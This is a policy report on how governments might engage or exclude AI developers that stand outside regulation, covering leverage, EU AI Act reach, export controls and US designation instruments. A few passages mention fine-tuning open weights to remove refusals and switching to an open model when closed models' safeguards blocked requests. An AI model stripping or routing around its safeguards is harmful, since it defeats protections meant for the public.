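# Engaging or excluding AI developers that operate outside the regulatory system

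## Which AI developers stand outside the regulatory system?

Several governments now have binding rules for companies that build AI models, but not every developer follows them. Some decline the voluntary agreements that exist alongside the law. Others say the law doesn't apply to them or publish their work anonymously, and governments have deliberately excluded a few. Officials dealing with such a developer must decide whether to keep talking to it, in the hope of getting information and concessions, or to exclude it by blocking its products or telling others not to deal with it. The decision is hardest when the developer could undo the rules for everyone else, because officials may lose what influence they have by excluding it but may reward it for staying out if they keep talking.

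In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek, a Chinese maker of AI models, for information about its chatbot. The company replied that it had not entered the Italian market and that the EU's data protection law did not apply to it. The authority found that people in Italy could still reach the chatbot through its website, and it ordered an immediate limit on the processing of their data (Garante privacy, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025*, 2025).

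A few terms need fixing before going further. The *formal regulatory system* is the binding rules of a jurisdiction together with the official codes and agreements attached to them. It always belongs to some particular jurisdiction, so a company can be inside the system in Brussels and outside it in Washington. A *non-compliant developer* is a maker of AI models that breaks, refuses or denies the force of rules a government wants it to follow. *Engagement* is any deliberate contact through which officials try to learn about a developer's conduct or change it, and it is *conditional* when benefits and penalties depend on stated conduct by the developer. A *working channel* is something more than a single exchange of letters: regular contact through which information, requests and commitments pass. *Designation* is a formal government act that names an actor as a risk and attaches restrictions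 to dealing with it. (EU officials also use the word for classifying a model as especially risky, which brings the developer extra duties and does not cut it off from anyone.)

The EU's AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models. It has relied mainly on technical dialogues with companies and expects to use its formal powers where it judges those talks insufficient, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In late August 2026, the office sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies that had neither joined the talks nor published the required summaries of their training data, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports. The recipients included Chinese firms, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي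 يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which adds that a request is not a finding of breach.

### Five kinds of outsider

A *holdout* declines a voluntary code or agreement. The best-known is Meta, which refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted the code to help developers show that they comply with the law. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, who complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Most of Meta's large American competitors did sign. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

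DeepSeek is one of the foreign firms that deny jurisdiction. Unlike Meta, which objected to the contents of a document, DeepSeek disputed the Italian authority's power over it. According to the authority's press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), the company's position is that "European legislation does not apply to them". Officials have to settle whether the law applies to such a firm before they can discuss what it requires.

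Some firms are plainly within a regulator's reach because they have users and business in the jurisdiction, but they contest or defy what it wants of them. The example here is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which makes the chatbot Grok. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a formal investigation in January 2026 into X, the social network that carries Grok, after manipulated sexually explicit images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there. The opening of an investigation does not show that anyone defied an order, but investigations like this can lead to orders, appeals and defiance, and each side knows who the other is.

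Some AI developers are anonymous or dispersed, which makes them hard for regulators to reach. Many companies release *open weights*, model parameters published for download, which they cannot later recall. Anyone with the skill and a modest amount of computing power can alter such a model, for instance by training it to stop refusing requests, and post the result under a pseudonym. Regulators may have no company or address to contact, and other people can still modify the same original weights.

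The last kind of developer is one that a government itself has excluded. In 2026 the United States government designated Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, during a contract dispute, without having found that Anthropic had broken an AI regulation.

These categories describe situations more than companies, and one company can be in several at once. xAI signed only the safety chapter of the EU code's three chapters, so it is a partial holdout as well as a party to the Grok dispute. Anthropic's own government shut it out, but the Commission lists it as a full signatory of the code. Describing a developer as an outsider therefore requires naming the system it is outside.

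### A refusal, a breach and a designation

People often speak of Meta, DeepSeek and Anthropic in one breath, as companies in trouble with a government. Legally they have little in common.

Refusing to sign a voluntary code is lawful. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the code is one accepted way of showing compliance with the EU AI Act, and that a developer that does not sign must show compliance by other means and argue that those means are adequate. Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) notes that companies that decline lose the legal certainty a signatory gets. They also have no seat on the taskforce of signatories that the AI Office chairs. There is no deadline for signing, so a company that declines can still sign later. Companies that sign must still comply with the Act.

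A breach requires a legal duty, conduct that falls short of it, and a finding of breach by an authority or court. The Italian order is such a finding. In it, the authority lists the articles of the data protection law that it says DeepSeek violated, including by failing to answer its questions properly. The company had the right to appeal to a court.

A developer can defeat the purpose of a law in many ways without breaking it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) calls this "avoision", a blend of avoidance and evasion, and sorts the ways of practising it under the AI Act into three tiers. A firm can try to stay out of the Act's scope, for example by keeping its product at a distance from the EU market or by putting a human between the model and the decision so that the system looks less autonomous. It can try to fit into an exemption, such as the one for scientific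 research. Or it can accept that the Act applies and arrange to fall into a category with lighter duties. The paper acknowledges that there is little documentation so far of avoision under the AI Act, and it relies on precedents from other fields, such as a Chrysler car designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. Because avoision is legal, a regulator cannot punish it, and the remaining options are to amend the rule or persuade the firm.

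A government can designate an actor it regards as a risk, even if that actor has broken no rule. The designation also affects third parties, who have to stop or limit their dealings with the actor. In any talks that follow, a firm that has broken a rule can end the matter by complying, at least in principle, but a designated firm may have no rule to comply with and has to find out what the government would accept.

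### How the EU AI Act applies to developers abroad

DeepSeek's answer to Italy concerned data protection law. A foreign developer would struggle to defend the same answer under the EU AI Act. Under *Article 2*, the Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, whether they are based in the Union or in a third country. It also applies to foreign providers and users of AI systems when people use the system's output in the Union.

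Whether the EU's AI Act applies depends on whether the model counts as general-purpose and whether its developer has placed it on the EU market. The Commission's rule of thumb is that a model is general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the individual arithmetic steps of training) and can generate language, or images or video from text. A model is placed on the market when it first becomes available in the Union, whether through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service or an app that contains it. The law firm Freshfields also lists public catalogues, hubs and repositories, and notes that the release must happen in the course of a commercial activity, though it can be free of charge. So a company in Hangzhou or California that posts its weights on a public hub open to Europeans has very probably placed them on the EU market, even if it has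 no office or paying customer there. A developer could still argue otherwise, because the Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Article 54 of the EU AI Act also gives officials a way to reach foreign developers. Before placing a general-purpose model on the market, a provider from outside the Union must appoint an authorised representative inside it by written mandate. The representative checks that the provider has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties, keeps a copy of the documentation for ten years, and gives it to the AI Office on a reasoned request. Officials may deal with the representative in addition to the provider or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the mandate at once and tell the AI Office why. Friedl (2025)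 notes that EU lawmakers have for years used broadly similar representatives in data protection and in the rules for online platforms and medical devices.

Providers must appoint their own representatives, and a company that denies jurisdiction will not do so. Among other violations, the Italian authority found that DeepSeek had not appointed a representative under the parallel duty in data protection law. The Act also deliberately exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence, with public weights and architecture, unless the model presents systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10^25 operations of training compute. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, but the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to ask about either.

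The law covers people who modify someone else's model even less. The Commission interprets it as making them providers only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, the modification would have to use more than 3.3 × 10^23, and a fine-tuning run that removes safety training could need a thousandth of that or less. Anonymous modifiers therefore almost always fall outside the provider duties. This exempts many harmless hobbyists, but it also means that only other laws apply to modifiers who cause harm.

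The Commission's powers to enforce these duties began on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that they include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. However, a model that was on the market before 2 August 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, so a developer whose older model falls short today may still be acting legally.

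### What it means to disrupt governance

Developers outside the regulatory system matter only if they can disrupt governance. One with few users and a weak model can ignore Europe's AI rules with little consequence for anyone. Outsiders can disrupt governance in four ways.

Most plainly, a developer outside the regulatory system can cause the harm that lawmakers wrote the rules to prevent. From 2 December 2026, the EU bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material. If twenty companies build models that refuse such requests and one does not, people who want this material will use that one company's model. Similarly, a single permissive model could be enough to help someone develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, so a high average rate of compliance offers little protection against these harms.

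An outsider can also draw users away from rivals that comply. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance can cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add as much as 17% to development costs. A firm that avoids this expense can charge less or release its product sooner. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model AI regulation as a game between governments and companies, and expect non-compliant products to stay on the market and distort competition where regulators tolerate evasion. According to the Italian authority, DeepSeek's chatbot was downloaded millions of times within days of its launch. Users can therefore move quickly, though the downloads aren't evidence that lax compliance attracted them.

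This can easily give rivals a reason to stop complying. In the same model, a company complies when evasion would cost it more than compliance, or when it fears that the regulator will get tougher later. Every evader that goes unpunished weakens both motives for the rest. The logic is sound, but Lancieri and colleagues call their framework stylised, and its conclusion about AI firms is a prediction rather than an observation.

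Finally, a developer can block enforcement with the protection of a state. Italian officials cannot collect a fine in Hangzhou without Chinese help. States can also protect developers through diplomatic pressure. In 2025, while Meta was refusing the code, President Trump was calling for a pause to the AI Act. Governments have their own reasons to protect developers, since they compete to host the industry. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that this competition leaves governments to choose between regulatory arbitrage, in which firms exploit the laxest regime, and separate, incompatible regimes.

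The five kinds of outsider differ in which of these they can do. An anonymous modifier can cause harm but has no state to protect it. A large holdout that otherwise obeys the law causes no forbidden harm, but its example may tempt others to hold out too. Anthropic's case fits none of the four very well, so it is better evidence about exclusion as a tool than about how to handle a disruptive developer.

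### Where the question comes from

Governments and mediators have argued for decades about whether to talk to armed groups that reject the rules. Some say that talks give these groups legitimacy and teach others that violence works. Others say that a group left out of a settlement is free to wreck it, and scholars of peace processes call such a group a *spoiler*. A developer that could wreck a regulatory regime resembles a spoiler, but the comparison is easy to overstate, because AI companies do not use violence to get into negotiations.

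Very little research on AI addresses the question directly. Yew and colleagues ask how firms might evade the AI Act and how lawmakers could close the gaps. Lancieri and colleagues come closer because they model moves and countermoves, but the regulator in their model can respond to evasion only by stepping up enforcement or tolerating it, not by negotiating. Evidence on whether to keep a working channel with a company that evades the rules therefore has to come from a handful of disputes in 2025 and 2026, most of them unresolved, and from other fields, where the other party was a militia or a bank.

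## What leverage do they hold over governments?

Whether officials should talk to a developer or exclude it depends partly on each side's *leverage*, which is its ability to make the other worse off, or to withhold something the other needs, if they reach no agreement. Even a very capable model gives its developer no leverage over a government that neither needs nor fears the model.

In John Nash's 1950 bargaining model, each side has a fallback, the result it gets without a deal. In the simplest version, the two sides split equally whatever a deal adds to the sum of their fallbacks. Suppose a deal between a regulator and a developer is worth 10 in total, the regulator's fallback is worth 4 and the developer's is worth 2. The deal adds 4, so the regulator ends up with 6 and the developer with 4. If the regulator's fallback drops to 1 because a ban would no longer keep the developer's AI model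 out of the country, the deal adds 7 and the developer ends up with 5.5. If the regulator's fallback stays at 4 but a ban would shut the developer out of its main market, reducing the developer's fallback to 0, the developer ends up with only 3. These numbers are invented, and in a real dispute neither side knows the other's fallback, but the example shows why the same AI model can give its developer more leverage over one government than over another.

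### Weights that nobody can recall

A regulator can order a company to switch off a hosted chatbot because the company runs the servers. A ban on published weights is much less effective because the weights are on other people's machines. But once the developer has published them, it can't offer to recall them in return for a concession. It can still bargain over whether and when to publish the weights of its next release, and what tests to run first.

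The next release matters more if open models are close to the best closed ones. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, puts the average lag since January at four months (Edwards and Emberson, 29 May 2026). That is 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general capability, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Later estimates are similar. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used a different method and got 4.4 months in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest figures are in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which counts the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, it put the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177.

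The lag is longer for some of the skills that worry governments most. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models on cyber capabilities. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, though it adds that poor hosting of open models may exaggerate the gap in private tests.

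Even if a government persuaded every closed developer to withhold a dangerous capability, an open developer that refused to cooperate could, by these estimates, publicly release something comparable within three to eight months. This gives governments a reason to want a channel to the open developer.

The threat is smaller than benchmark scores suggest because few people can run the largest open models. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a configuration of 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. In Mozilla's comparison, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top score, and the best that fits on one chip scored 23 below. Most users of the strongest open models therefore depend on companies that have data centres and that governments can find.

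### Users who would resist a ban

A large user base makes it politically harder for a government to exclude a developer. Customers who have built on the developer's model will lobby in their own interest to keep it available, whether or not the developer asks them to.

Chinese open models have acquired such a base in the West. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies built seven of the ten models with the most traffic in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes software developers' requests to hundreds of models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models' share of business use there rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026. OpenRouter's customers shop around for price, so these shares probably overstate Chinese use in the wider economy. Revenue is also divided very differently from traffic. Closed providers took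 96% of what customers spent on models there between May and September 2025.

Western companies also put Chinese models into their own products. NVIDIA, the American chipmaker, offers DeepSeek V4 through its own hosted endpoints and has built it into several of its toolkits for AI agents. Z.ai sells through Amazon's cloud. According to Engadget's *Deepseek is coming to Windows Copilot+ PCs*, Microsoft announced versions of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 for its Azure cloud and for Copilot+ PCs, a line of Windows computers. The Windows version was a small model for software developers to build on, so the announcement doesn't mean every Windows user runs DeepSeek. But such a model runs on the computer itself, without DeepSeek's servers, so a government that wanted to remove it would have to deal with Microsoft.

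The US government met this resistance in July 2026. Less than a week after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the White House accused Chinese firms of improper *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs, and hinted at sanctions and a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Nvidia's chief executive published a letter against restrictions on open models. Microsoft, IBM and Dell signed it, Google and OpenAI joined a day later, and by that weekend 235 companies had signed, according to @IT. China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM, 2026) then cited the opposition of nearly 200 American start-ups in its own protest. In October, the US government ordered civilian federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek's models, which is far narrower than a ban on private use. The lobbying may explain why the government chose the narrower measure, though no public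 evidence proves it.

### Governments as customers

A government that relies on a developer's product hurts itself if it excludes the developer before finding a replacement. The American military, for example, relied on Claude when the government designated Anthropic in 2026. The developer's leverage lasts only until the government can replace the product, so an agency that keeps a second supplier ready removes much of that leverage.

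In 2026, attackers broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open models. Hugging Face asked closed frontier models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests, so it turned to Z.ai's open GLM model, which had no such limits, as @IT recounts. A ministry under attack could also find that it has no alternative to such a model.

An American supplier may also have to stop serving foreign governments even if it wants to continue. A Shenzhen trade bulletin lists two US Commerce Department decisions in which customers abroad had no say. The issue of 22 June 2026 lists a decision to bar foreign parties from using two AI models, and the issue of 6 July lists the revocation of an export-control order on Anthropic's core models.

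### What only the developer knows

Developers know what data they trained their models on, which internal tests a model failed and what nearly went wrong. Officials who lack this knowledge can't easily tell which rule would work, or whether a firm is being honest when it warns about the cost of a rule. They may offer a developer concessions just to learn what they are regulating.

Even Beijing seems to need this kind of information from companies it supervises closely. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on AI and, before finalizing them, required companies to register exports of the listed technologies. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no earlier revision of the export-control catalogue had come with an interim register, and this one appears to be a way to collect data for the final decision. Companies must still judge for themselves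 which activities to report.

Open developers hold less of this leverage than closed ones. Barry could measure GLM-5.3's cyber skills because anyone can test the model, and a government institute could do the same without asking Z.ai. Training data and training code usually stay private even when the weights are public, so a tester can establish what an open model does but may not know why.

### Leaving a market or withholding a product

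A developer can also threaten to withhold its product from countries with strict rules. In July 2024 Meta announced that it would keep its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The threat works best when a government fears falling behind and no rival offers a similar product. Carrying it out costs the developer its revenue from that market, so a firm with many paying customers there has much more to lose than one with none.

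Developers can withhold models without leaving. Meta has moved from the open Llama models to the closed Muse Spark, and Alibaba published a small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a permissive licence while restricting commercial use of the largest version. @IT reports that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and publishing its weights, increasingly for commercial reasons. Officials may therefore find it hard to tell whether a company that threatens to withhold a model had already decided to do so for business reasons.

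### Protection by a home state

DeepSeek can ignore a good deal of foreign pressure because a powerful government defends it. After the US order of October 2026, China's commerce ministry demanded that Washington revoke the measure and promised to take "all necessary measures", according to The Korea Times' *China says US' DeepSeek ban disregards Xi-Trump consensus*. It also asked the US to use the two countries' AI dialogue. Officials trying to change one company's conduct can therefore end up negotiating with a state, which may retaliate in unrelated industries or trade the company's case for something else.

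China has carried out such threats before. In June 2026, after the United States added companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", MOFCOM (2026) put ten American entities on an export-restriction list and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement. In August it answered American import bans with five countermeasures, including retaliation against seven American companies and tighter controls on drone parts bound for the United States (CISTEC, *米連邦通信委員会（FCC）等による措置に対する中国の一連の対抗措置*, 2026). The American measures covered many industries, so this record is poor evidence of how much Beijing would risk for a single AI developer.

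The United States protects its own companies in much the same way. In August 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or rules he considered discriminatory. That December the EU fined X €120 million under its law on online platforms. Within weeks the US Trade Representative had named European firms that could face fees or restrictions, including the AI developer Mistral. The State Department had also barred five Europeans from entering the country, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the platform law. This pressure concerned platform rules more than AI rules, and it did not stop the Commission from opening an investigation of X over Grok in January 2026.

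### China's draft export controls

A state that protects its developers can also restrict them. On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Beijing had used the catalogue this way before, adding algorithms in 2020 after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless the app sold its American assets (The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, 2026).

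Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a leading model, including its weights and source code. A model would fall under the rule if it met any one of three tests, which Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) sets out:

- at least 10^26 floating-point operations of training compute;
- at least 2 trillion parameters;
- a place in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

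ChinaTalk found no released Chinese model above the compute threshold on 20 October, since the largest had used roughly 2 × 10^25 operations. Four exceeded the size threshold, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the size threshold but could still qualify through the rankings, which may count popularity or training efficiency as well as performance.

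The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, including through open-source release, so weights that labs have already published would remain available. It is less clear what a lab must do before publishing new ones, because the ministry also mentions automatic licences for open-source technology, and officials could later refuse any kind of licence. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is letting labs release open models for now while showing that it could stop them. ChinaTalk points out that labs have a reason to release large models quickly, before the rule takes effect.

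The proposed controls would not cover access through a programming interface or an app, but they would treat deploying a restricted model on servers abroad as an export. If Beijing applied the licence requirement strictly, Chinese labs would probably sell more hosted access and publish fewer weights. Foreign regulators would find hosted services easier to block. But unlike people who download weights, foreign users of those services would depend on the lab and on Beijing for continued access.

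The rules were not final by early December 2026. The consultation closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described them as a proposal. Only the registration duty is in force. It covers the licensing of model weights to users abroad, according to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026).

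### What governments hold

A government's most general form of leverage is the ability to withhold access to a large market. Losing access matters most to firms that earn money there, and several governments acting together can withhold more than one can alone. Lancieri expects countries with similar interests to form clubs around common AI rules, but also expects their rivalry over the industry to make this harder.

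Procurement is narrower but quicker to use, because a government can stop buying without finding a breach. It can also influence companies that never sell to the state directly. The American order on DeepSeek covers third-party services that use DeepSeek's models, so a software firm with federal customers now has a reason to choose another model for them.

Advanced chips give the United States and its allies leverage that most governments lack. The largest Chinese training runs, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, are some 25 times smaller than Epoch AI's tentative estimate of 5 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok 4, a model from July 2025. A shortage of compute explains part of that difference. Chip controls are an awkward bargaining tool, however, because once they are in place a government can no longer threaten to impose them and can only offer to relax them. Cloud access provides similar leverage over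 developers that rent their computing power, and pressure on cloud companies can also affect large open models that few users could run on their own hardware.

Governments can also act against people and property within their territory. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer who founded an AI company in Shanghai, was in the United States when prosecutors charged him with stealing trade secrets. A jury found him guilty in January 2026, although the conviction was partly overturned in August. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models and has American subsidiaries, signed a non-prosecution agreement with the US Justice Department, as the Shenzhen bulletin of July 2026 notes. China has the same power over its own founders. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but the Chinese authorities had the sale reversed.

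The balance differs among the five kinds of outsider. The table draws on the cases above and involves some judgement.

| Kind of outsider | Leverage it holds | Leverage it is exposed to |
|---|---|---|
| Holdout (Meta) | Large user base; can withhold products; American trade threats | European revenue, offices and staff; closer scrutiny |
| Firm that denies jurisdiction (DeepSeek) | Open weights; foreign users; Chinese retaliation | Chip controls; foreign hosts and customers; China's own export rules |
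| Firm within reach that contests the rules (xAI) | Users on X; American trade threats | Fines, orders and loss of market access; investors' concerns |
| Anonymous or dispersed modifier | Can republish at will; has little to lose | Removal by model hosts; prosecution if identified; reliance on other people's weights |
| Firm shut out by a government (Anthropic) | Official users' dependence; customers elsewhere | Lost contracts; restrictions on partners; home-state export orders |

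### Do capable developers always have the upper hand?

Better models add to most of the leverage described above, because they attract more users, are harder to replace and would do more damage if released without safeguards. This does not necessarily mean that governments can do less about the developers that make them.

But building such a model takes chips, data centres, skilled staff and a lot of money, and a government can interfere with each. @IT notes that OpenAI and Anthropic must keep growing at profitable prices to justify their valuations, so losing a large market would hurt them with investors as well as customers. Open developers have less revenue to lose but often need a backer, and China supports DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and others through state funds. The EU's fines also grow with turnover. Someone who modifies a model anonymously has no turnover, investors or data centre, so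 they are much harder to pressure than Google.

The modifier doesn't have the stronger position in a negotiation either. Someone officials can't find has no way to extract a concession from them and can't make promises for other modifiers. Officials there face an enforcement problem that involves hardly any bargaining.

Anthropic's case is the clearest counterexample to the claim. The company had one of the most capable models in the world, and the military relied on it. The government designated the company anyway, even though this reliance gave it more to lose.

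The developers in the strongest position are capable ones that publish their weights, earn most of their money at home and have a government willing to retaliate on their behalf. DeepSeek comes closest to this description. The US government can do little to the company inside China beyond limiting its access to chips, but it has much more power over the American businesses that host DeepSeek's models or build on them.

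## What does it mean to designate a developer?

American officials have used several legal instruments against DeepSeek and the businesses that carry its models. Some keep a firm's products out of government offices, and others cut off its supplies. Newspapers tend to call all of them bans, but private citizens can still use a firm's chatbot while it is under either kind. European authorities have their own instruments, which bind the developer more than its customers.

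### Excluding a supplier from government work

Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the US government can keep a supplier out of federal computer systems. The Act set up a council of officials from seven agencies that investigates suppliers and recommends orders, according to the final rule on govinfo. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion And Removal Order Against Acronis AG* describes the next steps. The Director of National Intelligence decides for the intelligence agencies, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for the military, and each can adopt, change or decline the recommendation. The supplier has 30 days to respond to the recommendation and, if an order follows, 60 days to appeal to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Officials published the first order, against the Swiss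 cybersecurity company Acronis, in September 2025, nearly seven years after the Act became law.

An order binds federal agencies directly. It binds their contractors through a contract clause, which the contractors must pass down to every subcontractor (Mayer Brown, 2026). According to an earlier version of the rule on govinfo, other private organisations don't have to remove anything.

The Act also lets the head of an agency exclude a supplier from that agency's own purchases without a recommendation from the council. The Department of War (the Pentagon) used this power against Anthropic in March 2026, along with 10 U.S.C. 3252, a statute that applies only to the military. Under that statute, the department does not have to notify the supplier or hear its reply. Mondaq's *Is Claude a Supply Chain Risk* says the statute also bars judicial review, although a court did review the Anthropic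 designation.

Section 3252 gives suppliers weaker protections than FASCSA, but it sets a stricter test for excluding them. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that a district court read section 3252 to require a bad motive by the supplier, while the D.C. Circuit held that FASCSA requires only a reasonable finding of risk. A developer with no hostile intent can therefore lose its government business under FASCSA.

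### The Entity List

The Commerce Department can add an organisation to the Entity List, an export-control tool, if specific facts give it reasonable cause to believe that the organisation is acting, or may act, against American security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to provide the organisation with items under American export control. Officials often presume they will refuse applications, as they do for Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company listed in November 2026 (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026). The restriction applies wherever the items are, so it binds a reseller in Malaysia as well as a factory in Texas.

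The effect of a listing can depend on whether it includes "Footnote 4", which extends the controls to foreign-made goods that rely on American technology. Investigators suspect Megaspeed of passing Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. When the Commerce Department listed the company, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, objected that the listing left out Footnote 4. Nvidia has most of its AI chips made in Taiwan, so McGuire expected the listing to have almost no effect. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, because a separate rule already controls advanced AI chips worldwide.

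An interagency committee can add a name to the list by majority vote but must vote unanimously to remove one. Officials can therefore threaten a listing more credibly than they can promise to lift it, unless the president presses every department to agree. Commerce also has more influence than its single vote gives it. Townhall's *Megaspeed Finally Put on Commerce Blacklist* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said several departments had agreed for months that Megaspeed should be listed, "but Commerce has the pen".

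The Entity List doesn't stop Americans from buying what a listed firm sells. Z.ai has been on it since January 2025, under its older name Zhipu AI, and still sells its models through Amazon's cloud.

The Pentagon has a separate list of "Chinese military companies", which mainly affects what the Pentagon itself buys. In June 2026 it added 65 names, including Alibaba and Baidu, which both make AI models. WuXi AppTec, a drug-research contractor on the same list, sued three days later and won an injunction in August. The Pentagon then removed WuXi but kept the right to list it again, according to Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026). WuXi did not have to offer the government any change in its conduct.

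### European orders against the developer

Under the EU's data protection law, a national authority can limit or ban a company's handling of personal data, as Italy did with DeepSeek. The authority can do this only if the company has broken that law, and the company can get the order lifted by satisfying the authority or winning in court. The order binds only the company, so someone in Italy who runs downloaded DeepSeek weights on their own computer doesn't violate it.

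Article 93 of the EU AI Act concerns the model itself. The Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a provider that ignores a request. It can request risk reduction only after evaluating the model and finding serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can turn the offer into *binding commitments* and close the case. The EU procedure thus allows negotiation before a model is withdrawn, whereas FASCSA gives a supplier a period to object.

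The table sets these instruments beside the American listing of foreign terrorist organisations, the usual comparison when people speak of blacklisting.

| Instrument | Who decides | Standard | What it restricts | Who must obey | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASCSA order | Head of Homeland Security, War or national intelligence, on the council's advice | Reasonable finding of supply-chain risk | Federal purchase and use | Agencies, contractors and subcontractors | Rescission or appeal; exceptions for single agencies |
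| 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Secretary of War or of a military service | Risk of sabotage or subversion; bad motive, on a district court's reading | Purchases for sensitive military systems | Military buyers and their contractors | Rescission or court ruling |
| Entity List | Interagency committee led by Commerce | Reasonable cause to see a threat to security or foreign policy | Supply of controlled goods, software and know-how to the firm | Anyone handling such items, in any country | Unanimous committee vote |
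| Data-protection order | National authority | Breach of data protection law | Handling of personal data | The company | Compliance or appeal |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Breach of duties, or serious concern about systemic risk | Offering the model in the EU | The provider | Compliance, binding commitments or court ruling |
| US terrorist listing | Secretary of State | Foreign group that engages in terrorism and threatens Americans or US security | Money, goods, training, advice and other services to the group | Anyone within reach of US law | Revocation by the Secretary or Congress, or court ruling |

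### When helping a listed group is a crime

In the United States, anyone who knowingly gives "material support" to a listed terrorist organisation can go to prison for up to 20 years. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court considered whether such support includes help with making peace. The Humanitarian Law Project, an American human rights group, wanted to teach members of the Kurdistan Workers' Party how to settle disputes peacefully through international law and how to petition United Nations bodies. It sued before doing so because it feared prosecution.

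The Court ruled against it by six votes to three. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help gives a group legitimacy and frees resources that it can spend on violence. He added that a group could use legal training to stall or manipulate negotiations. People may still argue publicly for a listed group, but not under its direction or in coordination with it. Justice Breyer, in dissent, found no good evidence that teaching peaceful advocacy helps anyone commit violence. He would have required proof that the helpers knew or intended that their help would further terrorism.

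The ruling concerned private helpers, so American officials can still meet a listed group when their government wants them to. But private mediators, who often do the early work in a peace process, now risk prosecution if they advise a listed group without approval, which the Secretary of State can grant for some kinds of help.

None of the instruments governments have used against AI developers goes that far. Officials can still meet DeepSeek's managers. An American university can test the company's models and publish the results, and an outside expert can criticise its safety policy and suggest a better one.

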